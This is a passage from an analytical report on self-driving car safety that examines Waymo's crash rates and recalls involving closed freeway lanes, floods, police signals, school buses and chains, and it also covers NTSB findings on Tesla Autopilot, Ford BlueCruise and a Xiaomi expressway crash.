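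Some critics argue that Waymo's comparison may mostly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking, because it sets new cars with expensive sensors against an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Insurance data partly address this criticism. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. There were 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for all human drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. The comparison still includes drunk and tired drivers. Teoh and colleagues regard that as a legitimate benchmark, but point out that beating it does not make a fleet "safe".

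Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because their crashes put fewer people at risk. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state carry no passenger. This can't explain the whole reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's airbag crashes are down by the same 82 per cent.

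Raw crash counts can overstate the danger of driverless cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months. In 41 per cent of the collisions that Waymo reports, neither vehicle changed speed by as much as 1 mph. A total like 797 is a poor measure of safety without the mileage and a common threshold for what counts as a crash.

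*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in San Francisco and found that Cruise crashed more often per mile. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The samples were small, about one million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, and the two fleets may have driven different streets at different hours. Still, the result suggests that confining a fleet to one city does not by itself give it a low crash rate.

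### Growing area by area or building a general system first

Waymo opens one area at a time and argues that good results in one place build confidence in its process for approving driverless operation, and therefore in the next expansion. Its fleet has grown to 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Between March and June 2026, the fleet covered about 3.9 million miles a week.

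Tesla wants a system that can drive almost anywhere from the start. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has long argued that roads are designed for eyes and brains, so a car with cameras and a good enough neural network should be able to drive on any of them. On this view, detailed maps and city-by-city preparation are an expense that will hold Waymo back. Tesla can also train on data from customers' cars driving in many places and kinds of weather, which can provide the margin recommended in the theory section.

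In practice, Tesla also began with a narrow domain. Its robotaxi service opened in June 2025 with a few cars in part of Austin, each with an employee in the passenger seat. Musk had said the cars would avoid junctions unless Tesla was confident they could handle them. Waymo does not build a separate driving system for each city. The companies differ mainly in how much evidence they want from one place before moving to the next, and in whether they rely on maps and laser sensors.

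The crash data can't show which strategy is safer. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and other companies do not, so it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash. Tesla has to report its crashes to NHTSA, but in 2025 it had the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes withheld as confidential. Teoh and colleagues' method would not work on reports without those descriptions.

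*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. This can show what kinds of crash a fleet is prone to, but not how often it crashes. The data end in 2024, before Tesla's service began.

Austin would be a good place for a direct comparison, because both companies have operated there. Waymo puts the human rate in Austin at 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, Tesla would need a little over 900,000 driverless miles without an injury crash to show that its rate was below the human one, and about 5.8 million to show that it was also below Waymo's 0.52. The human figure reflects the streets that Waymo uses, so researchers would have to recalculate it for Tesla's routes. They would also have to count miles with an employee on board separately, because the employee may prevent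 crashes that the system would have had alone.

### Crash rates as the domain grew

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less from city to city than the human rate does.

| Area | Miles, millions | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
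| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The highest Waymo rate is less than twice the lowest, while the highest human benchmark is more than three times the lowest. This is reasonable evidence that the system's performance carries over to new cities of this kind, though the evidence is weaker for Atlanta, where the rate is based on only about seven crashes. Because the human benchmarks vary so much, the percentage reductions depend heavily on them. Atlanta shows a larger reduction than Phoenix even though Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile in Atlanta.

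Crash rates show no sign of rising over time. In the IIHS data, Waymo's mileage grew more than fourfold from 2023 to 2024 while its rate of reportable crashes fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, though a fall of that size could be chance. In Phoenix, the cumulative injury rate was 0.58 at the end of 2025, according to *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record there. It had fallen to 0.56 by June 2026, which means the rate over those six months was about 0.5.

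None of this isolates the effect of a wider domain, because Waymo's software and hardware changed while its territory grew. The company pools data from all its software releases, since splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. It also chooses where and when to expand, and presumably enters places where it expects to do well. No operator has chosen its domain at random, but one could learn more by doing so. It could prepare ten districts, open five at random to driverless service, and compare them with the other five, where the same cars would still have a safety driver.

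The public figures provide almost no evidence about driving in harsher weather or on faster roads. Waymo's five areas have no appreciable snowfall, so neither the fleet's record nor the human benchmark covers winter driving. Waymo also limits its comparison to surface streets because it has too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. Human drivers generally crash less per mile on freeways, so adding freeway miles to Waymo's total while keeping a surface-street benchmark would make the fleet look safer than it is.

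### Rare conditions inside a good average

A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still behave very poorly in conditions that its cars seldom meet. Suppose one mile in 10,000 takes a car through an unusual scene, such as a road crew directing traffic by hand, and the injury crash rate there is 100 times the normal one. Waymo's fleet would have driven about 27,000 such miles and had about two injury crashes on them. Among 183 injury crashes, those two would raise the average rate by only 1 per cent, so someone would have to read the individual reports to notice the pattern.

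Koopman makes a similar objection to safety dashboards that combine everything into one figure. According to Infobae, he argues that they can serve as publicity that plays down rare situations, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo replies that its fleet drives millions of miles a week and regularly meets pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights, and that its crash rates would not be so low if it handled them badly. That is a good answer for hazards that come up every week, but it doesn't cover those that come up once a year or have not yet led to a crash.

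Rivers reports eleven incidents involving Waymo cars and closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. Waymo says that none of them caused a collision or an injury. If so, even a complete count of crashes would have included none of these incidents. California's regulator nevertheless judged the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard and barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

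## Recalls and incidents in conditions the limits did not keep out

Waymo had already restricted its freeway driving twice in 2026 and updated its software before its cars entered those closed freeway lanes in October and November. The case is therefore a good test of what happens when an operator narrows a domain in response to a known problem.

Most of the details come from recall filings, which US law requires companies to send to NHTSA when they find a safety defect. They must file even if they have already fixed the defect, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. A driverless fleet's recall usually means a software update or a new limit on where the cars drive, and the cars can stay in service.

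In some of these incidents, the condition was inside the domain and the system failed to recognise it. In others, the operator had excluded the condition but could not foresee where it would arise, or the system detected the condition but responded wrongly. A tighter limit helps only if the operator knows in advance where the condition will occur, and better detection does little if the system has already detected the hazard.

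### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2024, well before the public could take driverless rides on freeways, six Waymo cars got stuck on a coned-off road at an on-ramp to Highway 101, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). One car had pulled over among the cones, and other Waymo cars and several human drivers followed it in. Waymo said the car's only other route was the freeway. At the time, the company used Bay Area freeways only with a human at the wheel, so this limit on where the car could drive helped to trap it.

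Driverless freeway rides in California began in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The table shows what happened in 2026, based on Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and, for the company's November filing (26E086), on reports by Rivers and in Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

| Date | What the cars did | What followed |
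|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six passed ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | A pause in freeway driving, a software update from 16 June, and a return to freeways from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entered closed lanes | A narrower scope from 6 November, to reduce exposure to closures |
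| 9 November | Three entered coned-off lanes | An end to driverless freeway driving, in California by order and elsewhere by Waymo's choice |

The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. Because the roadworks were planned, Waymo could in principle have put them on the cars' maps, and its response included better awareness of closures. A month later, the Bay Area cars entered closed lanes through gaps between cones. Waymo attributes this to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

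Elliot Slade, a passenger who posted a video of his ride that week, said the car sped up among construction trucks while police chased it. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports that a second video showed a remote operator taking over before this happened. If so, remote help did not prevent the incident.

In the first version of the June filing, which NHTSA received on the 17th, Waymo promised only unspecified software improvements and new procedures. In the amended version, Waymo explains that the update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered a zone. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off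 Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to freeways to 29 July, starting in Phoenix, so the 25 June restart may not have included paying passengers.

On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). They are probably among the eight in the table. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding traffic back.

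California's DMV issued its order on 11 November, using the power it had gained in April to restrict part of a company's operations. The order covers Waymo's permits for driverless service and testing, so the company cannot run a car without a human driver on any freeway in the state. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) the same day, but the public did not learn of either decision until 17 November. Two days later Waymo filed the recall, which covers all 4,488 of its driverless cars. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a permanent remedy and its cars remained off the freeways.

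### Why the partial limit leaked

Taking every car off the freeways was bound to end the entries. The 6 November limit was narrower because Waymo wanted to avoid closures while still using freeways. This works only for closures the company knows about.

Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 freeway closures a month and wrongly enters one in 100, or ten a month. If the operator knows of 80 per cent of the closures in advance and routes its cars around them, two entries a month remain. To get down to one entry a year, it would have to know of more than 99 per cent. If it still knew of only 80 per cent, but improved the system's recognition of closures so that it wrongly entered only one in 1,000, there would be one entry every five months. These figures assume that unlisted closures are no harder to recognise than listed ones, but they may well be, since a crew that closes a lane in a hurry after a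 crash has less time to set out signs.

Waymo had three entries in the three days after the change, compared with about 0.65 expected at the earlier rate of eight in 37 days. That looks like an increase, but the entries come in clusters. If the three near Burlingame are among the eight, 18 of the year's 24 entries happened on only four days. The result on 9 November could therefore reflect one badly marked closure, and it does not prove that the narrower scope was useless.

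If one car misreads the cones at a road closure and drives in, the next will probably do the same, because the fleet shares the same software. Incidents are therefore likely to cluster, but the operator can prevent some of the later ones by acting quickly after the first. Suppose a driverless car reaches the closure every ten minutes. If staff take half an hour to notice the first entry and delete the road segment from the cars' maps, about three more cars will reach the site. If staff take only five minutes, they can redirect the next car before it arrives.

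Limits are still a sensible first response because an operator can impose them within hours, whereas Waymo took about six weeks to get new software onto its whole fleet after the entries of 18 May. But a freeway ban also moves trips to surface streets, where human drivers generally crash more often per mile. California's order may protect road workers while adding some ordinary crashes elsewhere, and Waymo has not published the freeway figures needed to check this.

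### Flooded roads

Waymo also narrowed its cars' operating domain as a recall remedy after a flood. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down, but drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that this happened in San Antonio. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo acknowledges that any of its 3,791 driverless cars might have done the same on a faster road.

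The system detected the floodwater but responded wrongly. It may not have been able to tell how deep the water was, because a camera can detect the surface of a flood but not its depth. Even so, stopping would have been safer.

The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It called this an interim remedy, and NHTSA told Waymo it still had to describe a final one.

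About two weeks after filing the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist attributes the suspension to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas. Either the cars met floods that the narrower scope should have excluded, or the floods were on slower streets, where the restrictions did not apply. In both cases, weather forecasts were too coarse, because they can warn of heavy rain over a city, but whether a particular underpass floods may depend on a blocked drain.

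### Instructions from police officers

Waymo's other November recall, 26E087, concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

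In the experiments with altered signs, three of four production cars kept a sign in memory after the researchers hid it. An officer's raised hand is harder to store because it applies until the officer waves the car on or leaves, whereas the software can drop a stop sign once the car has passed it. If the software drops the officer's signal too soon, the car pulls out into traffic, but if it never does, the car may wait at the junction long after the officer has gone. One possible rule is to keep the signal until the sensors have a clear view of where the officer stood and detect nobody there.

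The incident on Interstate 280 involved a less familiar instruction, the traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars with their lights on weave across all the lanes to slow the vehicles behind them, opening a gap where officers can clear debris or deal with a crash. Hogan was confused by his first traffic break but stayed behind the patrol car. The Waymo car passed stopped traffic and briefly used the shoulder, trying to get around the patrol. Several officers had to block its path with their cars, according to Freedom Bunker, and the highway patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

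California's new emergency rules are poorly suited to a moving obstruction. A company has two minutes to direct its fleet away from an area that officials have closed, but a patrol moving at 30 mph covers a mile in that time. Companies must also respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. An officer weaving across a freeway can hardly make such a call, though a dispatcher could.

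### Stopped school buses

A school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm is one of the most standardised signals on American roads. In the incidents that Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars stopped or began to stop for the bus, but then drove on while the signal was still on.

The software already included features to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. This version sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on. The buses and streets had not changed, but this stable environment gave no protection because the software had changed and test results from the old version no longer applied.

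Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025. It installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes, according to Michigan Public (2025). During one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. At least five violations in Austin came after Waymo assured the district it had fixed the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

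In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the fix had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. The query is reasonable, because a successful fix for a specific fault should bring violations close to zero. But the higher count after the fix does not by itself show that the fix had no effect, because that period was much longer. For example, if there were ten violations in the two months before a fix and 30 in the following year, the monthly rate would have halved.

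School buses run on a schedule, so they are easier to avoid than floods. An operator could keep its cars off bus routes at pick-up times until it had shown that the software worked, but Waymo's filing mentions only software changes.

### Gates and chains

Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions that the regulator had cited and nine more that Waymo supplied. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected or responded to the barriers.

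A thin chain is hard to detect. At 30 metres, a chain 1 cm thick covers about 0.02 degrees of the view, a little over half a pixel in a camera with 30 pixels per degree. The cars' domain includes car parks and driveways, where owners often close entrances with chains, so the limits did not exclude these barriers.

Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024, and the whole fleet had improved software by 26 December 2024. The recall of 1,212 cars followed in May 2025. Waymo says the new software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions but gives no figure.

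### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

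Asking a remote worker for help is a good response when one car meets a broken traffic light, but many cars asking at once can create a backlog. Suppose 800 cars each reach a junction where the traffic lights are out every five minutes, and one in four asks for help. That makes 40 requests a minute. If each request takes a worker 30 seconds, 20 workers can just keep up. With ten workers, 100 cars will be waiting after five minutes.

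CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions both the power cut and traffic disruptions during the city's Fourth of July fireworks. Unlike the power cut, the fireworks were scheduled, so an operator could plan extra staff or keep its cars away.

### Better signs, live data or a better model

The table gives a judgement on whether each remedy would probably have prevented the incident. The judgement is a guess where Waymo has not disclosed enough about the cause.

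| Case | What failed | Better signs or equipment | Live data | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps | Recognition, inside the domain | Yes, a barrier across the ramp | Yes, the closures were planned | Yes |
| Bay Area cones | Recognition, response or both | Perhaps, with closer cones | Only with exact lanes and hours | Yes |
| Closures on 9 November | Attempt to exclude them | Perhaps | Only if the list was complete | Yes |
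| April flood | Response after detection | Perhaps, a depth gauge | Yes, from a water sensor | Yes, if it estimated depth |
| Hidden officer | Response after detection | No | Unlikely | Yes, with a longer memory |
| Traffic break | Unclear | No | Only if patrol cars sent their position | Yes |
| School buses | Response after detection | No | Only by avoiding the buses | Yes, but a new model triggered the fault |
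| Gates and chains | Recognition or response | Yes, a reflective plate | Only for permanent barriers | Yes |
| Power cut | Response by many cars at once | Yes, backup power for the lights | Yes, an outage map | Partly |

The last column is nearly all "yes" because a good enough model would prevent almost any error, so it is a poor guide to what an operator should do this month. Live data is the most practical remedy for planned roadworks, since the highway authority already has a schedule. But the schedule has to include the lanes and the actual hours, because a crew that starts 20 minutes early closes a road that the map still shows as open.

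Physical changes are most useful where a human driver could make the same mistake, as several did at the ramp in 2024. On a road with a 65 mph limit, the MUTCD's guidance allows cones along a closed lane to be up to 130 feet apart, far enough for a car to drive between them. People usually treat the row as a continuous line, while a system may treat each cone as a separate obstacle to steer around. Placing the cones closer together might help such a system, but crews would have to spend longer beside fast traffic.

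None of these remedies covers the police cases well. Officers improvise because the normal signs and signals no longer fit the situation, so road agencies cannot standardise these scenes in advance. The car needs a safe default, such as staying behind any police vehicle that is moving slowly with its lights on.

### Waymo's reply and the regulators' reasons

Waymo says none of the eleven closed-lane entries caused a collision or an injury. It told Engadget that the two November recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In May it had said its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

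The DMV's case, as its spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED, is that the cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were present. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, he adds that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. To get the order lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Infobae reports that transport unions and road workers' associations are also concerned because workers normally rely on visual contact with a driver to prevent accidents.

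Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if each entry had a 24 per cent chance of causing a collision, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in eleven. The true risk is probably much lower, because the cars can still brake for people and trucks.

The DMV's stronger point is that the cars entered closed lanes again after Waymo had identified a fault, changed the software and decided that they were ready to return to freeways. Waymo had wrongly predicted how its own system would behave. The DMV has not published a comparison with human drivers, who also drive into roadworks, so it is uncertain whether the ban makes the workers safer overall.

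### What filings leave out

The filings list events but rarely include how often the cars met the same condition without trouble. If Waymo's figure of 10,000 construction zones a day still held in the autumn, its cars passed about 370,000 zones between 1 October and 6 November, and the eight entries amount to about one in 46,000. But that figure presumably includes small roadworks on city streets. If only one zone in 100 was on a freeway, the rate was about one in 460. Waymo has published nothing that shows which estimate is closer to the truth.

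Filings also depend on someone noticing the violation. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation because of a media report about a car that had come out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. Waymo's list of 12 citations and the Austin district's list of 19 passes differ partly because police do not cite every violation. A district that keeps no record of cars passing its buses would have nothing to send to a regulator.

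Descriptions of causes are often too vague to classify. When Waymo writes that its system misjudged priorities "and/or" failed to recognise a construction zone, an outsider cannot tell whether the car needed better detection or a better response. Because Waymo keeps its current limits private, outsiders also cannot check whether a later incident happened in conditions the limits prohibited or in conditions they did not address.

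The benefits of a limit are just as hard to count. If the scope of 6 November kept cars away from 100 closures before three cars entered one, the filing would record only those three cars.

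## Driver assistance used outside its stated domain

Waymo can take its whole fleet off the freeways by changing a setting, but a company that sells driver assistance (Level 2) usually lets its customers decide where to use it. The limits of the domain may appear only in the owner's manual. The manual for Tesla's Model 3 restricted Autosteer, the steering half of the company's Autopilot system, to "highways and limited-access roads", but drivers could turn it on elsewhere.

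The most detailed evidence about the consequences comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates crashes. It determines the probable cause of each crash it investigates and recommends changes, but only NHTSA can order a recall.

### Three fatal crashes on Autopilot

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was turning across a divided highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on roads with junctions like this one, but the software allowed it at up to 90 mph, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017). Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

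NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) attributes the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. It lists Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it permitted prolonged inattention and use contrary to Tesla's warnings. The NTSB asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to add safeguards that prevent drivers from using the systems outside the conditions they were designed for. By September 2019, the NTSB had rated the other five carmakers' responses acceptable, but Tesla had not replied, according to Fortune (2019). NHTSA had closed its own inquiry without finding a defect (*Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017).

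The next fatal crash happened on 23 March 2018 on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, a freeway where the manual allowed Autopilot. A Tesla left its lane and hit a barrier, killing the driver, Walter Huang, who had been playing a game on his phone. Autopilot had steered towards the same spot days earlier, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, and Huang had told relatives that this had happened several times. Restricting Autopilot to freeways would not have prevented this crash, but CollisionWeek (2020) reports that the NTSB still asked for an evaluation of Autopilot that covered foreseeable misuse and operation outside the intended domain.

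The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 closely resembled the one in Williston. A Model 3 on US Highway 441 drove under a lorry crossing from a farm entrance, and the driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* counts 34 side roads and driveways along five miles of the highway around the site, or about one every eight seconds at the car's speed of 69 mph.

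The driver turned on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact. Tesla told investigators that his hands had been off the wheel too briefly to trigger a warning, and that it had not designed the car's emergency braking to react to crossing traffic, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020). US 441 is a highway in the ordinary sense, so a driver could have read the manual as permitting Autosteer there.

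This time NTSB investigators said one contributing factor was Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. They also criticised NHTSA for having no way to check carmakers' safeguards.

### Tesla's case for leaving the choice to the driver

Tesla argued that domain limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. After the Mountain View crash, the company said the accident could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. SAE International's standard partly supports Tesla, since it makes the driver responsible for keeping a Level 2 feature within its domain. But the feature still has a domain, and the standard does not stop a carmaker from enforcing it.

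Tesla's argument is weak because drivers know much less than the company does. Tesla knew that it had not designed the emergency braking for crossing traffic, while a commuter knows mainly that the car has had no trouble so far. Suppose a lorry pulls out dangerously once in every 5,000 times a car passes a farm. Someone who passes twice each working day would on average wait about ten years to see it, and every uneventful trip before then would suggest that Autopilot works there. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how drivers learn from experience in this way to trust a system and then stop watching.

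### The 2023 recall

NHTSA began a second investigation in August 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside. It reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

| Kind of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
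| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer but not cruise control | 111 | 0 |
| Test version of Full Self-Driving in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Evidence unclear | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA set aside 377 of the 956 crashes for the reasons in the fifth to seventh rows, so the total is not the number of crashes that Autopilot caused. The frontal crashes are the strongest evidence against the system. In 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. In 82 per cent of the incidents with usable braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

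A lock based on road type would have prevented only some of these crashes. In the 145 cases where the car lost grip, the condition that mattered was the road surface, so the lock would have helped only if it happened to exclude that road. NHTSA compared Autopilot's domain with those of competing systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with permissive operating limits.

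In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. It accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, but it did not limit Autosteer to controlled-access highways. The remedy, as quoted by Teslarati, added checks when a driver uses Autosteer outside those highways or approaches traffic controls, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

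Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was enough. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the three main kinds since the remedy. According to Tesla, part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. That part therefore depended on voluntary compliance, as did the manual it was meant to reinforce.

The 20 crashes cannot reliably show how much the remedy helped. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same kinds in the year to August 2023, or roughly 17 a month, so 20 in about four months would be a fall of more than two-thirds. But the cars did not all receive the update at once, some reports arrive late, and nobody has published the miles driven on Autopilot in the two periods.

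### Full Self-Driving

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also a Level 2 system, and it is separate from the company's driverless taxi service. It changes lanes and responds to traffic signals on city streets, so its domain includes most of the junctions that Autosteer's manual excluded. NHTSA has two inquiries into the system, and restricting it to a set of permitted roads would not resolve either one.

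The first investigation concerns poor visibility. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall, covering about 3.2 million cars. Investigators are examining whether the software detects when glare, dust or something else in the air has degraded its cameras' view, and whether it warns the driver. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that nine crashes, one of them fatal, led to the upgrade. This is the problem of detecting an ODD exit when a human is the fallback. If the software doesn't detect that the cameras' view is degraded, it won't prompt the driver to look up.

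In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by the car website Electrek. The regulator is reportedly asking about a 2024 change that turned the degraded-vision warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

The second inquiry, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* quotes the regulator as saying that the system has "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws". The system's domain includes traffic lights, so these are failures to perform within the domain rather than failures to enforce its limits.

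The same article mentions 43 videos that NBC News found of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. The videos show that the car's attention checks can fail, but they are little evidence of how often this happens, because people film and post what is unusual. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closure on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators have not confirmed that the system was active.

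### Ford's mapped roads

Ford restricts the hands-free mode of its BlueCruise system to Blue Zones, which are stretches of limited-access highway that it has mapped and approved. BlueCruise also has a mode that requires the driver to hold the wheel and works on most roads with suitable lane markings. The hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph, and the hands-on mode at up to 113 mph.

Both fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated happened in hands-free mode, on roads that Ford had approved. On 24 February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E travelling at almost 75 mph hit a car stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the stopped car's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph at night in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and its driver was impaired by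 alcohol and probably using a phone.

The San Antonio crash exposed a gap between the declared domain and the system's capability. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors have previously detected it moving. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars, and braking hard for a bridge could also cause a crash. Ford would not expect the separate automatic emergency braking system to recognise a stopped car reliably at such speeds at night. The speed limit on that stretch of Interstate 10 is 70 mph, so a driver could use BlueCruise on an approved road, within the speed limit, at a speed where the cruise control would not slow for a stopped car. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limitation.

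Ford relied on the driver to handle what the system could not, and used a camera to check that he was watching the road. The camera system warned drivers who looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In the five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver looked at the road three times, for a total of one second.

The NTSB praised Ford's Blue Zones because they do not depend on drivers following instructions. It criticized Ford for allowing hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits and for letting drivers switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise was on. It asked Ford to require emergency braking and to stop the system from speeding excessively. WardsAuto reports that NHTSA has also opened an investigation.

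### Roadworks on a Chinese expressway

A similar crash in China led to much faster regulation. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was driving itself at 116 km/h, under a driver's supervision, on an expressway in Anhui province. Roadworks had closed its side of the road and diverted traffic to the other side. Xiaomi said the car detected an obstacle, gave a warning and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier at around 97 km/h, two to four seconds after the warning, and three students died.

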